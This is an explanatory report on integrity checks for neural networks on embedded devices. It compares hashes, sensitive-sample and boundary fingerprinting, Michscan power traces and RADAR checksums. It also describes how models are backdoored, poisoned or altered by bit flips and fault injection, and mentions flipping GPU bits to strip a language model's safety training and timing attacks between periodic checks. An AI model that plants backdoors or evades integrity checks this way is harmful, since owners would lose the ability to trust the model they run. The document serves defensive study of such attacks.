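# Synchronous and asynchronous integrity checks for neural networks on embedded systems

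## The models, the devices and the two ways to time a check

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "person" or "no person", by multiplying and adding with these weights layer by layer. One such pass is called an inference. Many networks now run on embedded systems, the small computers inside doorbells, pump monitors and robot arms, where nobody looks at the weights again after installation. The weights can still change if malware overwrites them, a technician loads the wrong file or a memory cell loses its charge. An integrity check tests whether the model on the device is still the one its owner approved.

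Such a test compares something taken from the device with a reference value that the owner recorded from the approved model. The reference is often a hash, a short fingerprint of the stored bytes that in practice changes if any byte changes. It can also be a checksum that takes less computation, the model's output on a known input, or a trace of the power the chip draws as it computes. A hash can suffice when the checker has white-box access, meaning that they can read the weights. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) explains that other tests are useful because the checker may have only black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs, and because a hash reacts to changes that do not matter, such as an edited comment in the model file. Researchers have therefore developed the sensitive sample, an input crafted so that small changes to the weights change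 the model's output, and the fragile watermark, information hidden in the weights that breaks when anybody alters them.

Checks also differ in when they run. A synchronous check occupies the model or runs as part of an inference, so the device's service has to wait for the check or share time with it. Synchronous checks include query-based checks, which feed test inputs to the model and compare the outputs or physical traces with recorded ones, and in-line checks, which work inside each ordinary inference. An asynchronous check runs on its own schedule, usually by reading the stored weights. It needs no inference, and no inference waits for its result. The choice between them depends on how much a check slows or interrupts the service, how much harm can occur before it reports, and which alterations it can detect.

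Integrity checks don't show whether the approved model was any good, so a model that already had a backdoor when it was approved will pass every one. Monitoring a model's behaviour is a separate task. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor that tracks whether a running model's internal features stay within trusted ranges, and presents it as a complement to weight checks.

### What the weights are and where they lie

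Training usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers. For a small device, engineers then quantise the model: they replace each weight with an 8-bit integer and keep one scaling factor for many weights together. This cuts storage to about a quarter. MobileNetV2, a common image model, shrinks from 13.6 MB to 3.4 MB in the figures of Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*. If the stored bits are b₇ down to b₀ and the scaling factor is Δ, the weight that the network computes with is

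W = Δ · (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀),

a formula that *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of backdoors planted through memory faults, gives in compact form. A stored 5 is 00000101. If its lowest bit flips, the weight becomes 4 and hardly anyone will notice. If its top bit flips, it becomes −123. Not everything shrinks to 8 bits, though. The biases, constants that a layer adds to its sums, usually stay at 32 bits, and attackers have found a use for that.

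Small models typically run on a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, flash memory that keeps its contents without power, and a little SRAM for working data. The ten microcontroller boards that Le and colleagues tabulate have clock speeds of 120 to 480 MHz, 256 KB to 1 MB of internal SRAM and 1 to 2 MB of internal flash. Such chips draw milliwatts. Far smaller ones remain in production, including the MSP430G2553, which is a target in *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) and has 16 KB of flash, 512 bytes of SRAM and no hardware multiplier.

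On these chips, the weights normally go into flash, next to the program. Developers following Google's instructions for its microcontroller runtime convert the model into a byte array and place it in read-only program memory. The operating system and libraries also take up flash, so models often have to stay below 250 to 500 KB, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025). SRAM is the tighter limit because it has to hold the activations, the intermediate values passed from layer to layer.

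Flash is harder to write than to read. *Design-Space Exploration of Distributed Neural Networks in Low-Power Wearable Nodes* (2025) reports that writing one 32-bit word on the nRF52840, a wireless microcontroller, takes 41 µs with the processor halted, and that flash of this kind survives on the order of 10,000 write cycles. Rewriting 512 KB would therefore halt the processor for more than five seconds, not counting the erasure that flash needs first. Malware on such a chip could not swap a whole model in and out between two camera frames, but it could swap a handful of weights, or a whole model that the developer has put in RAM.

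Larger embedded boards are closer to desktop computers. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, for example, run Linux and pair a processor with a GPU and gigabytes of DRAM. Devices of this class draw 5 to 25 W. On these boards, the weights exist in several places at once. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how they move through a Jetson. The application loads the model from the drive into DRAM, typically once per start, and the chip then fetches each layer's weights from DRAM on every inference. Some accelerators also hold weights temporarily in their own small buffers. A hash of the file on the drive therefore covers a copy that the running model no longer uses.

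Speed varies even more than memory. In *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025) ran six models on a microcontroller with a neural processing unit (NPU), which is circuitry built for neural-network arithmetic. MobileNetV2 took 320 ms and about 21 millijoules per inference on the ordinary core, and 8 ms and 0.4 millijoules on the NPU. A larger object detector went from over ten seconds to 84 ms, while a tiny digit recogniser ran slower on the NPU. A test inference uses roughly as much energy as a real one, so the energy needed for a query-based check can differ by a factor of fifty between the core and the NPU.

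### Why one inference runs at a time

The runtime matters as much as the chip. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of a widely used runtime, which Google now calls LiteRT for Microcontrollers. It is an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that goes through the model's list of operations and looks up the weights for each.

The application gives the interpreter one contiguous block of memory, called the arena, and the interpreter allocates all the memory it needs from that block during start-up. It allocates nothing afterwards, so memory fragmentation cannot cause a device to fail after months of running. To keep the arena small, a planner works out when each intermediate buffer is first and last needed, sorts the buffers by size, and packs them so that buffers whose lifetimes don't overlap can share the same bytes. As a result, a layer's output may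 overwrite an earlier layer's input within the same inference.

Running the model is then a single blocking call. The application writes the input, calls the interpreter, gets control back when the last operation is done, and reads the output. Google's introductory example does this several times with different numbers. A test input has to wait until the current frame is finished and its result has been read out of the arena, and the next frame has to wait for the test. Engines that compile the model into C code have the same constraint. The one in *te-comp* (2026) also uses one static arena, which holds the model's input and output.

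David and colleagues note that two interpreters with separate arenas can run from different threads, and several models can share one arena if they never run at the same time. Neither option helps much on a small chip. A second arena uses more of the scarcest memory. For MobileNetV2, Fanariotis and colleagues measured an activation buffer of about 1 MB, larger than the 712 KB model itself. On a single core, the two threads would also have to share the processor. A Linux board has enough memory for a second copy of the model, but that copy competes for the same accelerator, and testing it reveals little about the weights used for real inputs.

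The stored weights sit outside the intermediate buffers and inference only reads them, so a check can read them during inference without altering the weights or the buffers. This makes the asynchronous check possible. The check still uses processor time and memory bandwidth, so it can slow inference even though inference does not wait for the result.

### How a model comes to be altered

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) sorts attacks on deployed models into three groups. In a Trojan or backdoor attack, the attacker retrains the model so that it works normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model on bad data, often changing only a few layers, to make it worse on one class or on all of them. Fault injection disturbs the hardware to change values in storage or in transit. The standard example of a backdoor, which Gao and colleagues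 reproduce, is a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a small mark on it. A backdoor of this sort changes many weights slightly, while a fault may change a single weight a lot.

The most direct route is to replace the model. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) score attack routes on the industry's ten-point severity scale, giving 7.5 to interference with model updates, 6.1 to rewriting the memory through an exposed interface and 5.7 to fault injection. Software vulnerabilities are another route, and the cheapest chips do little to contain them. In *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*, Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024) planted a buffer overflow in a demonstration program on an open-source microcontroller without memory protection, then used it to run their own code and send the whole data memory, including the model,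 out through the serial port. Their aim was theft, but code running on that chip has unrestricted access to memory, so the same vulnerability would let an intruder change a model held in RAM.

An attacker may also hide a backdoor in the computational graph without changing the weights, as *ShadowLogic* (2025) does. The graph describes which operations run and in which order. Checksums over the weights don't detect this backdoor, so a hash has to cover the graph as well.

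A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and requires no access to the model as such. Some flips happen by accident. Others come from Rowhammer, in which a program activates the same rows of DRAM so often that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge and flip, although the program has no right to write there. In 2019 Rakin and colleagues showed how to search a network for the few bits whose flips do the most damage. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) starts its short history of the field with their attack. By 2025 attackers could plant a backdoor in a full-precision network with one flip, or remove a language model's safety training by flipping bits in GPU memory.

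These attacks needed all or much of the model's exact weights and had to hit exact bits. Neither is necessary any more. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) first flipped random bits in quantised models to see where the damage comes from. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a random flip in an 8-bit weight tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 0 percentage points, compared with 75 for a random flip in one of the 32-bit tensors. This is because a flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps but can change a 32-bit bias by about two billion. The 8-bit tensors hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so accidental flips mostly do little harm, but an attacker can target the 32-bit tensors.

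Their attack, CoarseHammer, accepts a flip anywhere in those small tensors and uses neither the weights nor any test data. With ideally placed faults, it reduced ten models to guessing in 81.5 to 100% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of at most 24 flips. The smallest of these models was a speech-command network with 22,600 parameters, which would fit on almost any microcontroller. However, the complete attack on real hardware ran on a server, and it needs DRAM that the model shares with an attacker's process. A single-purpose chip with its weights in flash has neither the shared DRAM nor the attacker's process. The result still affects what a designer can leave out of a check, because the biases, though few, are the bytes that matter most.

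Physical faults can affect devices that Rowhammer does not. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) recounts that Breier and colleagues induced such faults years ago with a laser on a microcontroller-class network. Horvath and colleagues have since induced them on current Jetson boards with electromagnetic pulses. Their target is a hardened device that boots only authenticated software, protects the model file on disk, and encrypts its DRAM. By default, though, nothing on these boards verifies that the DRAM contents are intact. A pulse during an inference may corrupt only that inference, but a pulse while the weights are loading corrupts the copy in DRAM until the next reload, even though the file on disk stays intact. In one such load on a robot-arm controller, eight weights, all below 0.05 in magnitude, changed to values such as −24,768 and −977. All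 eight reference movements that the researchers then tried were erratic, with deviations of up to 192 degrees.

### Three questions about timing

Calling a check "synchronous" or "asynchronous" conflates three questions: whether the check needs the model to run, whether the service waits for the check, and whether an output leaves the device before the check's result is known.

A check can make the service wait even if it doesn't need an inference to run. For example, if a device hashes all its weights before every inference, the service waits for the hash each time. Horvath and colleagues consider this added latency a reason to check only the most critical layers, or to verify in idle moments or at set intervals. The same hash of the same weights is synchronous when it runs before every inference and asynchronous when it runs in idle moments or at set intervals.

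Checks that run during inference also differ in whether the accelerator waits for them. *SILK* (2026), a scheme for language-model accelerators, notes that authenticating a model at load time guarantees nothing about the data the accelerator fetches later. The strict remedy is to verify before use, which means the accelerator buffers a block and waits for its check before computing with it. A designer can also let computation and verification overlap, but must then contain the effects of unverified data until the check completes.

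In *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a microcontroller sends a proof with every result, and the receiver waits until the proof has passed before accepting the result. The method builds on remote attestation, a protocol in which a device proves the state of its memory to an outside verifier. Attestation alone shows what software is installed but not what the device computes afterwards, so the added proof shows that the intended code ran on the intended model. It adds 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, to the running time.

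*VeriSplit* (2024) uses what it calls asynchronous verification. A device that offloads inference to neighbouring devices uses their answers immediately, saves the intermediate results, and later repeats some of the computation to see whether it matches. This avoids delaying the service but requires running part of the model again.

| Method | Needs the model to run? | Does the service wait? | Output out before the verdict? |
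|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs between ordinary inferences | Yes | Yes, during each test | Yes, for outputs between tests |
| Full hash before every inference | No | Yes | No |
| Each block of weights verified before use | Yes | Yes, block by block | No |
| Proof attached to each result | Yes | Briefly, on the device | Yes, but the receiver holds it back |
| Recomputing stored results later | Yes, in part | No | Yes |
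| Hash of stored weights in idle time | No | Not for the verdict | Yes |

Only the last row describes a strictly asynchronous check, one that needs no inference and makes none wait for its verdict. Its drawback, shown in the right-hand column, is an exposure window, the time during which an altered model can be used before a check reports it. Test inputs also leave such a window, and running them occupies the model.

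### An assumed device

A hypothetical battery-powered camera makes the trade-offs easier to follow. It has a single-core microcontroller and 512 KB of weights in flash. An inference takes 80 ms, a new frame arrives every 100 ms, and the chip can hash 10 MB per second. These are round numbers in a realistic range. The weights would fit in the flash of all ten boards in the table by Le and colleagues, though only just on the smaller ones. The inference time falls between the 47 ms and 320 ms that Fanariotis and colleagues measured for two image classifiers on a processor core alone. The hashing rate is a guess for software hashing without special circuitry. Memory bandwidth would not limit it, since the four microcontrollers in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) have bandwidths of 67 to 252 MB per second.

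On this camera, one pass over all the weights takes about 51 ms and a test inference takes 80 ms, but each frame leaves only 20 ms free. Neither check fits in that time, so a designer has to drop frames, delay them, or split the check into smaller parts.

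## The case for checking a model by querying it

On the assumed camera, reading all the weights takes less time than one test inference. Supporters of query-based checks justify the extra time on the grounds that a query tests the model that is actually running and can be used by people who can't read the weights.

### Testing the model that gives the answers

A hash check of the file on disk can pass while the network computes with corrupted weights in DRAM, as on the Jetson boards that Horvath and colleagues attacked. A test input goes through the same weights, runtime and accelerator as an ordinary camera frame, so an error in any of them can show up in the output.

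*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) argues for querying a model when the party running it may be dishonest. If a customer uploads a model to a cloud provider, a dishonest provider can return the original file or its hash while serving an altered or cheaper model. If the customer instead sends an input through the ordinary service, the answer has to come from the model in service, unless the provider recognises the input as a test. Malware on an embedded device can cheat in the same way, because software that can overwrite the weights can often also report a stored copy of the correct hash.

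One argument for querying is that the checker may not have access to the weights. Paul and Zuzak describe a buyer who licenses a model for a small device from a vendor who hides the weights to protect its intellectual property. The buyer can run the model but can't inspect it, and the vendor may not want to help with checks. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, point out that once a model is on a cloud platform, even its developer can verify it only by querying it. This argument is weaker when the checker owns the device, because a buyer can hash an encrypted model file without decrypting it. Queries are therefore necessary only where the chip blocks all reading of its flash or the model runs on somebody else's machine.

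A query also needs little reference data, just one number per test input if the checker compares only the predicted class. The inputs take more room. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels occupies about 27 KB, so eight would take 221 KB of the camera's flash unless the owner sends them over the network when needed.

### Why a query occupies the model

Querying a model means running an inference, and a microcontroller's runtime handles only one inference at a time. Testing the copy that serves real inputs therefore takes it out of service until the query finishes.

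There is another reason to give checks that compare power traces exclusive use of the device. Everything on the chip draws current from the same supply, so a second task would alter the trace. Paul and Zuzak assume that their devices run only one application.

The time and energy needed for the check therefore depend on the number of queries. On the assumed camera, four queries take 320 ms and eight take 640 ms, during which the camera has to delay or drop several frames. For MobileNetV2, measurements by Fanariotis and colleagues imply that eight queries take 2.6 seconds and 168 millijoules on the processor core, or 64 ms and about 3 millijoules on the NPU.

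Ordinary images make poor test inputs because a careful attacker leaves the answers to them unchanged. A face recogniser with a backdoor triggered by a particular pair of glasses still identifies everyone correctly until someone wears those glasses. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) reports that querying backdoored models with randomly chosen images detected only 10 to 20% of the alterations. Most research on query-based checks has therefore gone into finding better inputs.

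### Inputs that amplify a change in the weights

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the conference version of their 2018 work, derived such inputs from a standard approximation. Let f(W, x) be the model's outputs for weights W and input x, and let d be the change that an attacker makes to the weights. If d is small, then

f(W + d, x) ≈ f(W, x) + (∂f/∂W)·d.

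The first term on the right is the approved model's output, which the owner has recorded. The second is the difference the checker looks for. The derivative ∂f/∂W is a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. The checker doesn't know d but can choose x, which affects the entries of the table.

For example, in a model with a single weight, f = w·x, the derivative with respect to w is x. If an attacker raises w by 0.01, the output moves by 0.001 for the input x = 0.1 and by 0.01 for x = 1, so the second input is ten times as sensitive to the tampering.

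For a real network, He and colleagues add up the squares of all the entries and look for the input that makes the sum largest:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ/∂W‖².

This is a sensible target when nothing is known about the attack. If d has a fixed length and a random direction, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to S. But an actual attacker's d is not random. A real model has far more weights than outputs, so for any one input, the weights can change in many directions without changing the output, to first order. A large S makes it unlikely that an attacker who doesn't know the test inputs will choose one of these directions by chance.

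To produce a sensitive sample, the owner starts from an ordinary image, computes how S changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases S. Any pixel that leaves the valid range of 0 to 255 is set to the nearest limit. The owner repeats this for a set number of steps, but stops early if the image drifts too far from the original, because the result should still pass for a natural picture. The owner needs the weights to do this, but only does it once, before deployment. Generating each sample took He and colleagues 3.2 seconds on a server with a graphics card.

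They included only the last layer's weights in W because, they argued, all existing attacks had to modify that layer. That was true of the retraining attacks they studied, but a bit flip can hit any layer, and the biases that Abumandour and colleagues exploited occur throughout a network. A change in an early layer often alters the last layer's input, so these samples may still detect it, though they aren't designed to.

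#### The problem of inactive neurons

A single sensitive sample can miss changes to some weights. In many networks, a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its summed input is negative. The next layer receives the neuron's output α multiplied by the weight w on the connection. If α is zero for the chosen sample, the product is zero whatever w is, so an attacker could change w by any amount without affecting the network's output for that sample.

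The remedy is to use several samples that activate different neurons. The owner generates a large pool of samples, 500 in the experiments, and selects from it greedily. The owner first picks the sample that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

He et al. then tested the samples on four kinds of tampering. They counted an alteration as detected when the altered model gave at least one sample a different top label than the original model did. This is the hardest setting because the checker sees no probabilities. The table gives the percentage of alterations missed, averaged over 10,000 repetitions.

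| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Poisoning, any wrong label for a stop sign | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Poisoning, one chosen wrong label | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Compression of the model | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.04 |

When the model returned only labels, reducing the miss rate to one in a thousand took between 28 and 189 queries with ordinary validation images and between 2 and 18 with the selected sensitive samples. When the face recogniser returned probabilities to two decimal places, a single sample detected the backdoor every time. A device owner can usually read such probabilities from the output buffer, so the label-only figures overstate the number of queries needed on embedded devices.

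The method produced no false positives because inference is deterministic, so the same weights and input give the same output. On an embedded device, it avoids false positives only if the owner records the reference outputs from the model in its final form. The compression that He and colleagues treated as an attack reduced numerical precision fourfold, and engineers make the same reduction when they convert 32-bit weights to 8 bits. Outputs recorded before that conversion could make a legitimate model fail the check. A runtime update that changes rounding could have the same effect, so the owner would have to record the references again after each such update.

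### Inputs near the decision boundary

A large change in the output doesn't always change the label. Suppose the approved model gives class *a* the highest score and class *b* the second highest, and let m be the gap between them. To first order, the label switches to *b* when

(∂f_b/∂W − ∂f_a/∂W)·d > m.

Sensitive samples make the left side larger. The alternative is to make m small by choosing an input close to the model's decision boundary, so that even a slight change in the weights can alter the result.

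*Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He et al., 2024) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs for which the model gives two or more classes equal probability. Changing the weights moves this boundary, so an input close to it may end up on the other side.

The images that a network repeatedly learns and forgets during training, classifying them correctly after one round and wrongly after the next, are a natural example of such inputs. The model spreads its probability more evenly over the classes for these images. Yin and colleagues build on this observation with a method that adjusts an ordinary image step by step to reduce the variance of the class probabilities. The method needs those probabilities but not the weights.

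In an earlier version, described in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) trained a second network to generate the images. Before that training, the classifier gave one of the network's images a probability of 0.975 for a single class. After they trained the network for low variance, the classifier gave another image a probability between 0.182 and 0.216 for each of five classes. When they then fine-tuned the classifier with backdoor data, many of the images' labels changed within the first round.

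It is less obvious that having more than two classes meet at the chosen point helps. Bai and colleagues argue that it does, and in their experiments their samples outperformed both sensitive samples and PublicCheck, including against bit flips. Their proof is less convincing. It defines sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the outputs before and after tampering, and assumes that tampering shifts the boundary equally often in every direction. For a point where k classes meet, this gives log k. But the formula also gives log k for an untampered model, so it measures how evenly the output is spread across classes rather than how far tampering moves it. The inequality above gives a simpler reason. When several classes score almost as high as the top class, more kinds of weight change will put one of them first.

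#### AID and PublicCheck

*AID* (2021) combines the two approaches. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the method extends the search for samples that activate many neurons by also requiring each one to lie near the decision boundary. It keeps samples near the boundary by reducing the variance among the model's raw class scores. These samples, called edge-points, can reveal a change in an otherwise inactive part of the network, and a small shift is enough to change their label. Using at most four edge-points and only the model's top label, AID detected eight kinds of alteration, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, with no false positives.

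Gao and colleagues say AID's main weakness is that the search for such samples becomes slow when a network has very many neurons. This matters little for the small models on microcontrollers, especially since the owner can run the search on a desktop computer.

Wang and colleagues built PublicCheck for cloud services, where the users of a model want to verify it without trusting the provider. An independent server produces the test inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The server changes the code until the model labels the rebuilt image differently, which locates the boundary between the two labels. It then adds random noise to the code, about as large as that change, to produce new images close to the boundary on both sides. A filter removes unnatural-looking images. The server needs only the model's answers, and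 it can keep producing fresh inputs so that nobody has to use the same one twice.

PublicCheck reached 100% detection with about seven queries, and with fewer than ten in every configuration that Wang and colleagues describe. Under the default settings, five queries were enough for three backdoor attacks and for pruning, which removes the least important weights. Seven were needed when all the starting images came from a single class, and nine when the noise was ten times as large. On a pruned image classifier, two PublicCheck samples detected 98% of the changes, compared with about 84% for two sensitive samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning selects weights using much the same signal as sensitive samples do, so it removes the weights to which those samples are least sensitive.

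Much of this design is meant to keep a provider from recognising the test inputs. An owner who checks a device over its own interface may not need to disguise them as much. The query counts are the part most relevant to embedded systems, but Wang and colleagues did not run the models on embedded hardware. Their alterations also changed many weights at once, and a single flipped bit may be harder to detect.

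Inputs near the boundary also reveal information about the model. Paul and Zuzak note that this could make a vendor reluctant to supply them. Their method, Michscan, uses an arbitrary input and needs no help from the vendor.

### Michscan: comparing power traces

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes. Michscan uses this variation to get much more information from each test inference than a label or a list of probabilities would provide. The chip has to fetch an altered weight from memory even if it then multiplies that weight by zero, so a power trace may show changes that don't affect the output.

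The preparation takes place while the owner still trusts the model:

1. Paul and Zuzak choose one input at random and keep it fixed from then on.
2. They run it through the model 500 times and record the voltage drop across a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line, at 96 million samples per second.
3. They look at the frequencies in the recordings. On their board two peaks stood out, one at zero, from the constant power draw, and one at 225 kHz, which they attribute to the computation.
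4. They pass the traces through a band-pass filter that keeps only frequencies within 1% of 225 kHz.
5. They pick one filtered trace at random as the template and compute its correlation with each of the other 499. The correlation is 1 for two traces of identical shape and near 0 for unrelated ones.

The 499 correlations measure how much the traces of an unaltered model vary because of noise, temperature and other harmless influences. To check the device later, the owner runs the same input a few times, filters the new traces and correlates each with the template. The Mann-Whitney test then ranks the new correlations together with the 499 old ones. If the model is unchanged, the new values should be scattered among the old. If they cluster at one end, the test returns a small p-value, which is the probability of a ranking this lopsided arising by chance. Michscan raises an alarm when the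 p-value falls below a threshold.

Filtering makes this check fast enough to be practical. In raw recordings, noise hid the difference between an intact and a poisoned model. Averaging 150 traces revealed it, but 150 inferences would occupy the assumed camera for 12 seconds. After filtering, a single trace from each model was enough to see the difference.

#### The experiments

Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 core. The microcontroller ran four models, which were a spoken-keyword recogniser, a model that makes a yes-or-no decision about an image (the Visual Wake Words task), a ResNet20 trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and a three-layer network for the handwritten digits in MNIST. For each model, they made 100 altered versions with each of three methods. They inserted a backdoor by retraining the entire model, poisoned the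 model by retraining only the last layer on random labels, and used the bit-flip attack by Rakin and colleagues to select and alter four parameters in the last layer.

The experiments emulated these bit flips in software by running models with the changed values. This is a fair test of lasting changes to stored weights, because the chip computes with the same wrong numbers whatever caused them. It doesn't cover faults that last for only part of an inference.

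With either five or ten traces from the last layer, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no alarm in 400 checks of unmodified ones. Paul and Zuzak also altered one of the digit recogniser's middle layers 300 times, changing either the whole layer, one parameter or one bit. Michscan detected every case in that layer and in all later layers.

With three traces the results were poor. The table shows the number of alarms in every 100 checks.

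| Model | Backdoor | Poisoning | Bit flips | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 78 | 43 | 16 | 77 |
| Visual Wake Words | 61 | 52 | 27 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84 | 77 | 15 | 54 |
| MNIST digits | 59 | 47 | 9 | 26 |

For all four models, an intact model set off the alarm more often than one with flipped bits. Paul and Zuzak attribute the poor results to the sample size, since the Mann-Whitney test needs at least five values in each group. A small sample can explain the missed alterations, but not the 205 false alarms in 400 checks. A test on very few values should miss more alterations, but if its p-values are exact, it raises false alarms no more often than the threshold allows. Drift in the measurements wouldn't explain them either, because five or ten traces would have exposed the same drift more clearly, and with five or ten there were no false alarms. The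 drop from 205 false alarms to zero remains unexplained, which is a reason to repeat the experiment, preferably on several boards, before relying on the perfect score.

#### What p-value can five traces give?

The paper gives two different values for the threshold, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ percent (10⁻⁷). An unmodified device that runs a check every hour would raise a false alarm about once in 11 years at the first value and about once in 1,100 years at the second. An operator with 10,000 such devices would get roughly 880 false alarms a year at the first value and 9 at the second.

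It is also possible to work out whether five traces can get below either value. The most extreme outcome is that all five new correlations rank below all 499 old ones, or all above. There are

504! / (5! · 499!) ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹

ways to choose which five of the 504 ranks belong to the new traces, all equally likely if the model is unchanged. Two of them are this extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 / (2.7 × 10¹¹), or about 10⁻¹¹. That is far below both versions of the threshold.

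For large samples, however, statistical software often replaces this exact count with a normal approximation. The test statistic U counts the pairs in which a new correlation exceeds an old one. For an unchanged model its mean is 5 · 499 / 2 = 1,247.5 and its standard deviation is √(5 · 499 · 505 / 12) ≈ 324. In the most extreme case U is 0, which is 3.85 standard deviations below the mean and corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. No set of five traces can do better. The same calculation for other numbers of traces gives these minimum p-values:

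| New traces | Exact test | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

With the normal approximation, five traces could not have triggered an alarm at either threshold. The reported detections are possible only if Paul and Zuzak used the exact test or a threshold they didn't report. If a developer built the method into a product using a statistics library that defaults to the approximation, the check would approve every model, however badly damaged.

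Even the exact p-value is reliable only if an unmodified device keeps producing traces like the original 499. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that a failing component or a change in the environment can also shift the power consumption, and that Michscan can't distinguish such a shift from tampering. Their measurements put a looser limit on false alarms than the threshold does. No false alarms in 400 checks is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, hourly checks would produce a false alarm every five or six days.

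### Using idle time

Paul and Zuzak address the objection that checking a model this way interrupts its normal use. The device can collect the traces when it has no inference to run, or at intervals that suit the application. A small separate processor can record the traces and send them elsewhere for analysis, and the owner needs to record only the last layer.

These measures reduce the overhead of recording and analysis, but the device still has to run all five inferences through every layer. Recording only the last layer also brings back the problem of inactive neurons. If a changed weight follows a neuron that outputs zero for the fixed test input, the last layer's output stays the same, however many times that input is repeated.

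The amount of idle time depends on the application. A pump monitor that takes one reading a minute could easily fit in five inferences of 80 ms each, or 400 ms in total. The assumed camera has no time for even one test between frames, so its owner would have to wait until the camera is not in use or accept an interruption.

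## The case for checking inside every inference

If the camera's owner runs tests only in idle time, the camera acts on every output between tests without a check that the model was intact. An attacker who can flip bits while the model runs can do so between tests. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that mounts Rowhammer attacks at run time to get around periodic checks. Some faults disappear before the next test. The electromagnetic pulses that Horvath and colleagues studied can corrupt a single inference and leave the stored weights intact, so a later query or hash would not detect the fault.

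With an in-line check, the device accepts an output only if it has checked the weights or the computation behind it in the same run. The check has to add little overhead, because the camera makes 864,000 inferences a day and runs the check each time. The processor already has to fetch every weight during an inference, so a check can limit its overhead by working on the weights as they arrive.

### Sums over groups of weights

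Li and colleagues built RADAR to defend 8-bit weights in DRAM against Rakin and colleagues' bit-flip attack. They first ran that attack 100 times on each of two image classifiers, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in the smaller classifier, ResNet-20, hit the top bit of a weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 in the larger one, ResNet-18. Most of the targeted weights were small, between −32 and 32, and the flip turned them into some of the largest possible values. A check that detects top-bit flips therefore catches most of this attack's flips, and can be much simpler than a full hash.

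Before deployment, the owner divides each layer's weights into groups of G and adds up each group. From the sum M, RADAR keeps two bits as the reference value:

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2.

A top-bit flip changes a weight by 128, up or down, so it always changes S_B. For example, a group with the weights 5, −3, 20 and 10 has a sum of 32, which gives 0 for both bits. If the top bit of the 5 flips, the weight becomes −123, the sum drops to −96 and S_B becomes 1. If the 20 also becomes −108, the sum falls by another 128 and S_B returns to 0, but S_A is now 1. The check misses two flips in opposite directions because they cancel out. If the 5 becomes −123 and the −3 becomes 125, the sum is still 32 and neither bit changes.

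RADAR uses two secrets to make it hard for an attacker to choose bit flips that cancel out. The first is a mask, a 16-bit key for each layer that determines which weights RADAR adds and which it subtracts. Without the key, an attacker who flips two bits in opposite directions can't tell whether the changes will cancel. The second is interleaving, which spreads each group across the layer. With 128 weights in eight groups, for example, the first group takes weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. An attacker who doesn't know the spacing can't tell which weights share a group.

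During inference, the processor recomputes the two bits for each group as it loads the weights from DRAM. It compares them with the references in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't reach. If they differ, the processor sets every weight in the group to zero and continues. This works because most weights are close to zero, so zeroing a whole group does less harm than keeping one weight that is wrong by 128. The table shows accuracy in percent, with interleaving.

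| Model | Group size | Intact | After 10 flips | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15 | 18.01 | 81.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15 | 18.01 | 61.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79 | 0.18 | 66.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79 | 0.18 | 60.69 |

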